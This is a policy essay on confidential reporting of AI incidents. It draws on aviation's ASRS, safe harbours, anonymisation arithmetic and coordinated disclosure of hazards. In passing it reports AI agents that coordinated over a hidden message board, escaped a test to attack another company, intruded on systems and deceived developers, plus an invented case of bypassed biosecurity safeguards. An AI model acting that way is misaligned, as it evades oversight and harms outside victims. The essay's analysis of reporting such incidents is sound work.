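The best-known confidential reporting system grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

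In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme to collect such reports. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA also enforced the rules and might use their reports as grounds to suspend their licences. The FAA asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to run the programme instead. NASA knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it.

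The paper form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report within a few working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, they alert the FAA or the airport without saying who reported it. They may telephone the reporter to clear up details. Staff then stamp the strip with the date and post it back to the reporter, who then has the only proof of who sent the report. They also make the confidential report practically anonymous by removing the names of people and airlines and giving only the month and a six-hour block of the day in the public database.

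Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
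- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. The system does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA sends the report, with the reporter's name still attached, to the FAA and to either the accident investigators or the Justice Department.

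ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year and has passed two million. NASA warns that the counts don't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Some of the growth probably comes from pilots filing reports to protect themselves, but analysts can still learn from those reports.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies

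A government could easily copy the neutral recipient, the quick alerts and the stamped receipt, but the pilots' motive for reporting would be harder to reproduce. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that controllers may have seen it on radar, and that a few minutes spent writing a report might save their licence. Nobody outside OpenAI could see its agents' message board in May 2026. A regulator that didn't know about the board couldn't have punished the company for it, so a promise of leniency would have given OpenAI little reason to report it.

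The FAA's immunity also protects individuals, and it works because the FAA can take away pilots' licences. AI engineers have no such licence. An engineer who reports her employer is more likely to worry about losing her job and shares, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. She needs protection from the company, which a regulator's promise not to fine her does not provide. De-identification would also protect her less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few frontier developers.

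ASRS's exclusion for accidents would work well for AI. An AI version could take reports of the message board, while an attack that harmed another company would go to investigators. The exclusion for crimes would be harder to apply, because breaking into a computer is normally a crime when a person does it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. An AI scheme would have to state whether an agent's break-in counts as a crime.

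The FAA has a separate program for companies, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is a closer model for AI developers. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it reports the violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and carries out a repair plan that the FAA accepts. The airline gets no anonymity and reports directly to the FAA, which pilots were reluctant to trust.

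### What a safe harbour can cover

A safe harbour is a rule that limits penalties or legal liability for those who report in good faith. It can take several forms, none of which fully protects a company that reports.

| Form | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for late discovery | A company that finds an old incident and reports it promptly | The incident itself, and any delay after the company found it |
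| No fine for the reported event | The company, from the agency that made the promise | Other agencies, state governments and private lawsuits |
| No use in evidence | The report, in court | Logs, emails and witnesses that prove the same facts |
| Exemption from public-records law | The report, from journalists and competitors who request it | Court orders, leaks and other agencies that may see it |
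| No liability for sharing | The act of passing on information | Liability for the failure that the information describes |

A rule that excuses late discovery of an incident, but not late reporting afterwards, encourages companies to search their old logs. OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare breach and slow again to report it, so the rule could have excused only the first delay. In the Philadelphia case, according to Hoefer, Anthropic detected July's false tip in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The rule would have excused most of that delay. But it would equally excuse a company that never looks at its logs, unless it also takes into account what the company should have noticed, as the FAA's ten-day rule does.

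The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps a company's report to the government, and documents created solely to prepare it, out of court proceedings. A plaintiff can still demand the underlying logs. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the company can explain its mistakes to the agency without having that explanation used against it in court, and the victim loses no evidence that would have existed without the report.

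An exemption from public-records law protects much less. The exemption in SB 53 does not stop California's attorney general, who enforces the act, from using the reports.

### The federal advice and the December memorandum

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies not to delay reporting incidents. But at a private meeting on 12 November, it urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. It told the agencies that their standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the meeting, citing an anonymous official.

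This was advice that no company could rely on in court. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, states that the meeting discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule or new legal protection.

A presidential memorandum followed on 7 December, directing agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting. They must then take any lawful and necessary steps to encourage companies to share information with the government and each other (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

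News reports interpret the memorandum's own 12-month period in three ways. Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies are to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean report that also relies on Bloomberg, describes it as a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026) describes the memorandum as a temporary fix that covers the next year. Stan's version fits the word "immediately" better than a year-long deadline does. None of these interpretations gives companies 12 months of immunity. The 12 months of limited liability come from the November advice, which people have probably confused with the memorandum.

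The memorandum covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Stan writes that agencies are expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, but that companies must still fix the flaws they report. Fear of regulators seems to be one reason companies don't share more. Starks (2026) reports in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* that the bureau's Brett Leatherman said in September that industry misunderstood what the FBI does with incident data.

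An executive agency can limit its own enforcement, but it cannot stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Because the memorandum is about cybersecurity, a company whose agent had filled in the wrong government form, without hacking anything, could not be sure that the memorandum applied.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits private lawsuits by protecting companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats in specified ways. It does not protect them from liability for the security failure that let an attacker in. Stan reports that Congress let these protections lapse in January 2026, but EconoTimes cites a law approved on 2 September that moved the expiry date to 11 December. The protections were therefore about to end when the White House issued its memorandum.

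### Two hard cases

Four days after the task force's meeting, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's technical report describes warnings that its staff had before the attack, which could help the state show that it was foreseeable. Whether or not the state uses that report, lawyers at other AI companies will notice that OpenAI published a detailed account in August and was sued by November.

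None of the safe harbours above would clearly have stopped the lawsuit. The federal advice does not bind California. An evidence rule would protect a confidential filing to an agency but not a report OpenAI had published online, and Hugging Face has its own records of the intrusion. Conditions like the FAA's would probably also disqualify OpenAI, because the attack harmed another company and on-call staff had seen warning signs and advised that the test could continue.

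The same conditions could have protected an engineer who reported the message board in late May. That report would have been the most useful one to protect because it could have prevented the attack. Hugging Face would also not have given up any claim for damages, since it had not yet been harmed.

Google disclosed the Gemini intrusions only when a newspaper asked, nearly two months later. Under a rule like the one for airlines, a company would get no credit for a disclosure that someone else had forced. But a confidential report to an agency in the first week could have met the rule's conditions and left the public just as uninformed. Any safe harbour for AI companies should require them to tell the victims separately, within days. It could also accept reports from outside testers, since the lab that ran the Gemini test may have had its own evidence.

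### The objection that protection excuses negligence

Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate". If Bessent is right, a government that waives liability in exchange for reports weakens companies' incentive to be careful.

The FAA's disclosure programme had sound conditions, but the agency did not check whether Southwest Airlines met them. In 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The responsible FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, although the airline kept flying some of the aircraft before inspecting them. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million a year later, after two of its inspectors had taken the matter to Congress. Southwest eventually settled for $7.5 million.

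Defenders of safe harbours reply that the conditions for protection can exclude the worst conduct, as ASRS does with deliberate violations. They can also argue that without protection, incidents would often go unreported and so unpunished. That argument is convincing for an incident like the message board, which outsiders could not see, but much weaker for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim detected by itself.

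Governments can also ask companies for more in return for legal protection. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an approach in which companies receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and transparency. An audit would make it harder for a company to report a minor incident and hide a serious one.

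How much a government gives up by offering a safe harbour depends on how much liability companies already face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's act, even one that would be a crime if a person had committed it. If so, the government gives up little, but the safe harbour also gives companies little reason to report. Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that could change this. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under Trahan's draft, a company that reported that its agent did the damage might nearly settle the case against itself, because the plaintiff would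 not have to prove carelessness. Companies would then want protection for their reports much more than they do now.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and wants mandatory reporting. A government that can compel a report does not need to offer immunity in exchange, but it may still need to encourage candour, because a company can satisfy a legal duty with a short, vague report. Barring the use of reports as evidence in court would encourage candour while leaving fines and victims' claims in place. Companies would still be tempted to leave out the most embarrassing facts, so the agency would need to check some reports against the logs.

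## Anonymizing records when there are only a few frontier developers

NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing the name, the airline and the exact date from a report, because thousands of other pilots could have made the same mistake that month. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a state published a record of an unnamed frontier developer whose agents escaped from a test in July 2026, most people who follow AI news could identify the company.

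Two states will publish lists that readers could use to guess which developer an anonymized report concerns. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's DIGIT office to publish the names of the large frontier developers that have registered with it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives that state's emergency management agency the same task. The lists will leave out smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents, but there are unlikely to be many of those.

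### How few details identify a company

Identifying one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. Identifying one of 500,000 pilots takes about 19 bits, or about 19 well-chosen facts. Identifying one of five developers takes about 2.3 bits, so two or three facts can be enough. Doubling the number of developers to ten would add only one bit.

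Suppose that there are five developers, and that any reader of the trade press knows the following about them:

| Developer | Lets anyone download its models | Runs them on rented computers | Released a model in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |
| E | No | No | No |

A record of a downloadable model misbehaving on rented computers can only be about developer A. Knowing whether the model was downloadable and where it ran would also be enough to identify B or C. Distinguishing D from E takes a third fact, such as that the incident happened in the month of a release. An official could easily include all three facts without noticing that they identify the company.

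This arithmetic holds only if readers begin with no suspicions. If they already think there is a 60 per cent chance that the company is A and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others, only about 1.8 bits of uncertainty remain.

K-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced in 1998, is a standard measure of anonymity in computer science. A set of records is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on every detail that could help identify its subject. For incident records, k has to be the number of companies with matching records, because four matching records don't conceal their source if all four came from the same company.

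If the state publishes all three details in the table, k is 1, because each developer has a unique combination. If it publishes only whether the model was downloadable, k rises to 2, since A and B look alike and so do C, D and E. It reaches its maximum of 5 only if the state publishes nothing that distinguishes the five companies. A reader who works at one of them knows whether that company had the incident, so for that reader k is at most 4.

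### What a company can learn by subtraction

Even if a state publishes only totals, a company can subtract its own reports from them, which statisticians call a differencing attack. Suppose Cal OES, the California agency that receives the reports, announces that it reviewed four critical safety incidents last year. If Developer A reported three of them, it would know that a rival reported the fourth.

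A would learn more from a breakdown by type. If two of the four incidents involved stolen model weights and A had reported only one of them, A would know that somebody had stolen a rival's weights. It could then look for a competitor that had suddenly delayed a release or replaced its head of security.

Subtraction also works between states. From January 2028, California and New York will both report on the incidents of the previous year, using almost the same definition. New York's act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If California counted four incidents and New York three, the missing one might well involve an unreleased model that had never left a Californian laboratory. (It might also mean that one agency was slower to review its reports.)

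### Why random noise doesn't help

The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 census results by adding random noise, using a method called differential privacy. A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. If a clearinghouse set ε to 1, adding or removing any one report would change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A developer that had thought there was an even chance that a rival filed a report could then become at most 73 per cent sure of it from the published total.

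For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. Noise of that size would be negligible in a count of the roughly 100,000 reports that pilots and others send to NASA each year.

With a count of four, the noise would make the published total unreliable. After rounding, the state would publish the correct total only 39 per cent of the time, and it would be wrong by two or more 22 per cent of the time. Comparisons between years would be even less reliable, because both totals contain noise. If incidents doubled from two to four, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of 2, as large as the increase.

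Even this much noise hides only a single report. Hiding whether a company had filed three reports or none would take three times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 4.2, which is more than the total. A state that wants to obscure the number would do better to publish "fewer than five", because that is imprecise but still true.

### Other remedies

Delaying publication does little to hide a company's identity, because the number of companies that could be responsible stays the same and old news stories are as easy to search as new ones. The annual reports already involve a delay of up to a year, which may spare a company some bad publicity while it fixes the fault. Other developers, however, need a warning within days.

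Pooling several years makes noise matter less. Three years with four incidents each total 12, and noise of 1.4 distorts a count of 12 much less than a count of four. But pooling adds no companies, so k does not rise. The pooled periods also must not overlap. If a state published totals for 2027 to 2029 and 2028 to 2030, anyone could subtract one from the other to find how much 2030 differed from 2027.

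A more promising approach is to publish types of failure without describing events. An engineer can check whether her own company's agents can read stored passwords without knowing when or where an agent misused them. This works well for common failures but badly for unusual ones, which are often the most important. A notice about hundreds of supposedly isolated agents sharing a message board would have identified OpenAI. The agency could wait until a second developer had reported the same type of failure, but then its warning would come after the second incident.

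Lists of failure types also don't show whether incidents are becoming more common. An agency could publish the year's total separately, without breaking it down by type. A company that subtracted its own reports from the total would learn only how many its rivals had filed.

Mixing in reports from smaller firms and businesses that deploy AI would raise the limit on k. With 200 companies in the pool, identifying one would take about 7.6 bits of information. But this protects only records that any of the 200 could have sent, such as a report of an agent that made an unauthorised payment. A record of a model that deceived its developer during training could still come from only five companies. The California and New York forms also ask whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, and publishing the answer would undo much of the mixing. Few deployers will ever have an event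 serious enough to count as a critical safety incident under either law anyway.

The remaining option is to keep the details and restrict who reads them. Illinois's rules for independent auditors could serve as a model. They let a developer make auditors read sensitive material on its premises, limit their note-taking and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. University researchers could study incident records on similar terms.

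Vetting is less suitable for engineers at other developers. They have the most use for the details, but they could also identify a rival most easily, and they can't unlearn what they read. California law is also an obstacle, because the Legislature allowed officials to pass full reports to other parts of government but did not mention researchers. New York gave DIGIT more room by letting it consider extra publication requirements for information about the aftermath of an incident.

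A state could reasonably combine these last two approaches by publishing failure types and giving vetted researchers fuller records. With either one, competitors could still identify the company behind a distinctive incident.

### The case for naming companies

If anonymity is this weak, governments could name the companies instead. An anonymous record also harms innocent developers by leaving them under suspicion for something a competitor did. And a hospital or bank choosing between models has good reason to want to know whose agents have broken into other people's systems.

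The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), already does this for automated driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, obliges the manufacturers and operators it lists to report certain crashes. For driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises, a company must report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and at least one of these things happened:

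- somebody died or went to hospital;
- an air bag deployed;
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck.

The rules for fully automated systems are stricter and also cover some property damage. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. Anyone can download the data, which include the company's name and the vehicle's make, model and year. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

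Tesla used this option for its robotaxis. It was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact its narratives completely, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. In 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives. Electrek found that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, reported that at least two happened while a person was driving the car remotely. In one of them, the remote driver went up a kerb and into a metal fence.

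The redactions had therefore hidden facts that mostly favoured Tesla, and a useful warning for any company that employs remote drivers. The public knew which company was involved but not what had happened. An anonymised AI record would instead describe the incident and withhold the company's name, which would help engineers prevent the next failure but make it harder for customers to know whom to trust. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, although some technical specifications may deserve protection.

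The main objection to naming companies is that readers may compare their totals unfairly. NHTSA does not collect the distance each company's vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. It may also detect a larger share of its crashes. A manufacturer whose cars report every crash automatically will look more dangerous than one that learns of crashes from other people. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators contacted it after a month.

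AI developers would face the same problem. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching old test logs, and a company that had not searched its logs would have had nothing to report. Naming companies could therefore punish the careful ones, unless the state also published how many agent runs each company carried out and what share it had checked.

Police and bystanders see a crash, so a manufacturer gains little by keeping quiet about it. A developer can often keep a laboratory incident quiet, and the prospect of bad publicity would give it another reason to do so. A fair compromise would be to name the company when an incident affects outsiders and withhold the name when the company catches a near miss internally.

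### Protecting people rather than reputations

A company's reputation deserves much less protection than the privacy of the people involved. A large developer can defend itself in public, and the public has a legitimate interest in its safety record. An engineer who reports a fault may lose her job, and a family may not want strangers to read about a victim's death.

In its published crash reports, NHTSA names the company but removes personal information, including the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Even so, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) matched redacted reports about Tesla's driver-assistance systems to particular fatal crashes in the local news. The reports still gave the city, the month, the time of the crash, the vehicle and its speed. Lambert wanted to hold Tesla to account, but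 anyone curious about the victims could use the same method. A record of a death linked to a chatbot would carry the same risk if it gave the town and the month, whether or not it named the developer.

Naming a company also makes its employees easier to identify. Suppose five developers each have 100 safety employees. Identifying one person among all 500 takes about 9 bits of information, but only 6.6 if the company is known. An agency that names the company should therefore publish less about the team, the office and how it received the report.

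### The annual reports in California and New York

California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) require these reports to contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents officials have reviewed. Neither law defines "anonymized", but it probably covers companies as well as people, because companies will file most of the incident reports. Yet the lists of what officials must leave out mention trade secrets, developers' cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but not a company's reputation.

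A total of zero in California's first report would reveal that Cal OES had reviewed no reports from developers. If Cal OES reversed its decision and counted the Hugging Face attack, anonymizing the record would not hide the developer's identity. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state has already subpoenaed the company.

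In years with only a few incidents, both states would do best to publish the exact total and a separate list of failure types, with no dates or breakdowns. They could also discuss by name any incident that a company had already made public. Naming incidents may be difficult in California, where the act provides only for anonymised information. New York's report must also include anything DIGIT "deems relevant to frontier model safety", a clause that does not mention anonymity.

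California's attorney general must also produce an annual report on what whistleblowers at frontier developers have disclosed, and may not include anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But the whistleblower rules cover only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may be a few dozen people at some companies. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, and an employee might well try that first. If the attorney general then described the same complaint, the company would realise that somebody had gone to the state and might be able to guess who. The safest course is to publish only the number of whistleblower reports.

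## Withholding hazardous details from the public record

An incident report can be dangerous to publish even after officials have removed every name, because it may contain hazardous details, meaning information that would help someone repeat the harm. For example, if an AI agent broke out of a test through a flaw in widely used software, a full report would describe the flaw and the commands the agent used, and a criminal could copy those commands.

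Companies and agencies often withhold other information under the same heading of "security", for quite different reasons:

| Kind of information | Example | Whom publication could hurt | When the reason for withholding it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | The commands that exploit the flaw | Anyone who runs the same software | When those people have protected themselves |
| Trade secret | How the company trained the agent | The company | When competitors know it anyway |
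| Personal data | The name of the engineer on duty | The engineer | Possibly never |
| Embarrassment | Staff saw a warning and let the test go on | The company's reputation | It was never a good reason |

Some details stop being hazardous. Describing the agents' routes to the internet would have been much riskier before OpenAI closed them in early July 2026 than a month afterward. The agents' message board was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is hard to see how anyone could have attacked a company just by knowing the board existed.

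### Coordinated disclosure and the CVE system

Software engineers have for decades used a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure to handle hazardous details, such as a researcher's discovery that a malicious web page could read the passwords saved in a popular browser.

1. She privately tells the company that makes the browser, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. If several companies have the same flaw, she can ask a coordinator to contact them, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
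2. The company confirms the flaw and writes a patch.
3. Meanwhile a deadline is running, after which she will publish whether or not the patch is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center allows 45.
4. The company releases the patch with a public notice. The researcher may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks while people update their browsers.

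Without the deadline, a company could leave the flaw unfixed for years. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Public notices usually carry a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the model for Castro's proposed database of AI flaws. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, runs the research centre that maintains the list, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it. An entry names the product and briefly describes the flaw, normally without code for exploiting it. Engineers can reserve a number while a flaw is still secret. NIST copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products. Croxton and colleagues proposed an AI incident hub that would also take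 in CVE entries, because the CVE list contains no analysis and the NIST database uses only traditional cybersecurity measures.

The CVE system is struggling with the number of reports. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST used to try to analyse every entry but now adds details only to those that meet certain criteria. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's total passed 100,000 in November 2026, more than double the figure for 2025.

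Some entries are also fictional. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from a single online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the US government's database. An AI clearinghouse that published reports without checking them would probably have the same problem.

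The US government has started Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said officials had overstated what it could do, although it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Where the software model fails for AI

Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix, and a model's bad behaviour may not have one. A developer can train the model to refuse a dangerous request or add a filter that blocks it, but a reworded request may still get through. In that case, it is unclear when the details become safe to publish.

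The same trick may work on several companies' models, so if one developer blocks it and then publishes it, the others' models may still be vulnerable. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

Deciding what to publish is harder still when a model's weights have been stolen or are open for anybody to download. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have, so publishing a way around the model's safeguards could make those copies permanently more dangerous.

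*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal based on interviews with 66 experts, adapts the process for reporting software vulnerabilities to AI abilities that people could use for either attack or defence. Someone who finds such an ability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious cases to "defenders", who may be health agencies, power companies or other AI developers. Defenders can protect people even if nobody can fix the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks on what customers are buying.

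According to the proposal, defenders have time to act only if malicious people either do not know about the dangerous ability or cannot get a model that has it. Open weights give them the model, and the ability may not stay secret for long. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, many more groups could build a similar model within six to 12 months. How long details are withheld should therefore depend on how fast defenders can work, because waiting for a patch makes no sense if there will never be one.

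Whether to withhold details also depends on whether they are already public. Of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the CERT Coordination Center's and one of Google's include a question about whether the sender has published the flaw or soon will. A clearinghouse should ask this near the top of its form, because keeping an exploit from other developers protects nobody once it is on social media.

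### Tiered access

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes sharing different parts of a developer's reports with different recipients. Only governments would receive information about how the developer builds its models, such as their architecture and training data. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities and safeguards.

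This arrangement protects trade secrets better than it contains hazards. In its biosecurity example, the information that goes to competitors and outside experts includes evidence of dangerous abilities and details of how testers drew them out of the model. Kolt and colleagues recognise that recipients could misuse such information or that criminals could intercept it, and they want recipients to have strong security. A clearinghouse would still have to sort the same material again by how dangerous it is. It could reasonably divide access like this:

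| Reader | What they would see | What officials would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What happened, how serious it was, whether the danger continues, and what kind of detail is missing | Anything that would help someone repeat the harm |
| Vetted researchers | The type of failure, how often it occurred and how testers measured it | Working instructions and dangerous model output |
| Other developers | Enough to test and protect their own models | Dangerous output and the first company's trade secrets |
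| Security agencies | Full details in their own field | Hazardous details from fields they do not work in |

The last row follows Kolt and colleagues' suggestion that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the information about their own field. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests routing reports by letting recipients subscribe to labels. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and an agency could subscribe to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

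Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information only with developers that contribute some themselves. This rule is sensible for routine reports because it rewards contributing, but it is bad for urgent warnings because a company that has contributed nothing may have millions of users at risk.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that a report's level of detail depend on whether it is for the public, for reproducing the failure or for a court. It recommends that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative. The paper's reason is privacy, but free text is also where an official could most easily overlook a hazardous phrase.

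Tiered access does not make a central store safe. Longpre and colleagues warn that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their reporting tool avoids this by sending each report to the recipients the sender chooses and keeping no central copy. A clearinghouse needs central copies to compare reports over several years, but it could store the hazardous parts separately or leave them with the developer for officials to inspect.

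Some evidence should not enter the system at all. Merely possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, can be a crime, so a person who attached them to a report could be breaking the law. The tool screens for this at the start and directs the sender to the appropriate authorities instead.

### An invented biosecurity report

Suppose university researchers testing a released model find a way of asking questions that gets past its safeguards. The model gives what looks like useful help with a dangerous pathogen. The researchers tell the developer and the clearinghouse.

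A report that a model gave dangerous answers about a pathogen contains two hazardous details, the method of asking and the answers themselves, and few people need both. A biosecurity agency needs the answers so that its specialists can judge whether they would help anyone do harm. The answers can sound confident but be wrong, and if they are useless, officials can relax much of the secrecy. The clearinghouse sends other developers the method without the answers. They can test it with a harmless request that their own models normally refuse, so their engineers never have to see anything about the pathogen.

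Vetted researchers learn what type of trick got past the model's safeguards and how often it worked, but not its exact wording. The public entry might state that testers bypassed safeguards on a biological subject, that the developer has added new restrictions, and that officials know of no misuse, without naming the pathogen.

If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the clearinghouse could publish a general description of the trick once the other developers had dealt with it. It would keep the model's answers secret for much longer, perhaps permanently.

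Even the name of a downloadable model could be a hazardous detail, because a malicious reader would learn from it which model to download. Officials might withhold the name while DNA suppliers improved their checks. But hospitals and companies that use the model would then not know to replace it, so the clearinghouse would have to privately warn as many of them as possible.

### The redaction rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

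California's SB 53 (2025) lets developers redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports they must publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains almost identical wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

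These rules do not cover the confidential incident reports that developers send to the state. When officials share these reports with another part of government, California's law directs them to "strongly consider" the same kinds of risk, while under the New York State Senate's text DIGIT "may consider" them but does not have to. Neither law provides access for vetted researchers or other developers, so in practice there are only two tiers of access, the public and the government.

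A developer decides for itself which redactions to a published document are necessary, without needing approval in advance. Trade secrets and public safety are both grounds for redaction, and a company could explain a redaction too vaguely for readers to tell which one it was protecting. The five-year rule at least gives an investigator something to check. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A court might decide that a document with unnecessary redactions does not comply, but the act does not make that explicit.

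### The case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy argue that it mostly protects companies. The developer usually knows the most about an incident, so officials may have to rely on its opinion of what is hazardous, even though it also has the most to lose from publication. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation and legal liability among the reasons developers may hesitate to report. Both also give developers a reason to describe embarrassing facts as dangerous.

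Secrecy can also slow defenders. A hospital cannot guard against an attack method it has never heard of, and attackers may discover the method anyway. Hendrix and Faler write that since April 2026 AI has been finding software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. If an attacker can find the same flaw with AI in a few days, withholding the details for 90 days may do more harm than good.

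The large number of these discoveries is also a reason not to publish too early. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that one Anthropic model had found. Outages in November at Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation regulator suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Defenders with that much work need private warnings quickly and some time before the details are published.

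The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret for its own hacking operations. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that this process must change because AI will discover so many more flaws. A security agency that received every report of a dangerous AI ability might likewise be tempted to use an ability before warning the people it threatened. Such secrets can also leak, as they did before the 2017 WannaCry attack, which used a leaked National Security Agency tool and disrupted British hospitals.

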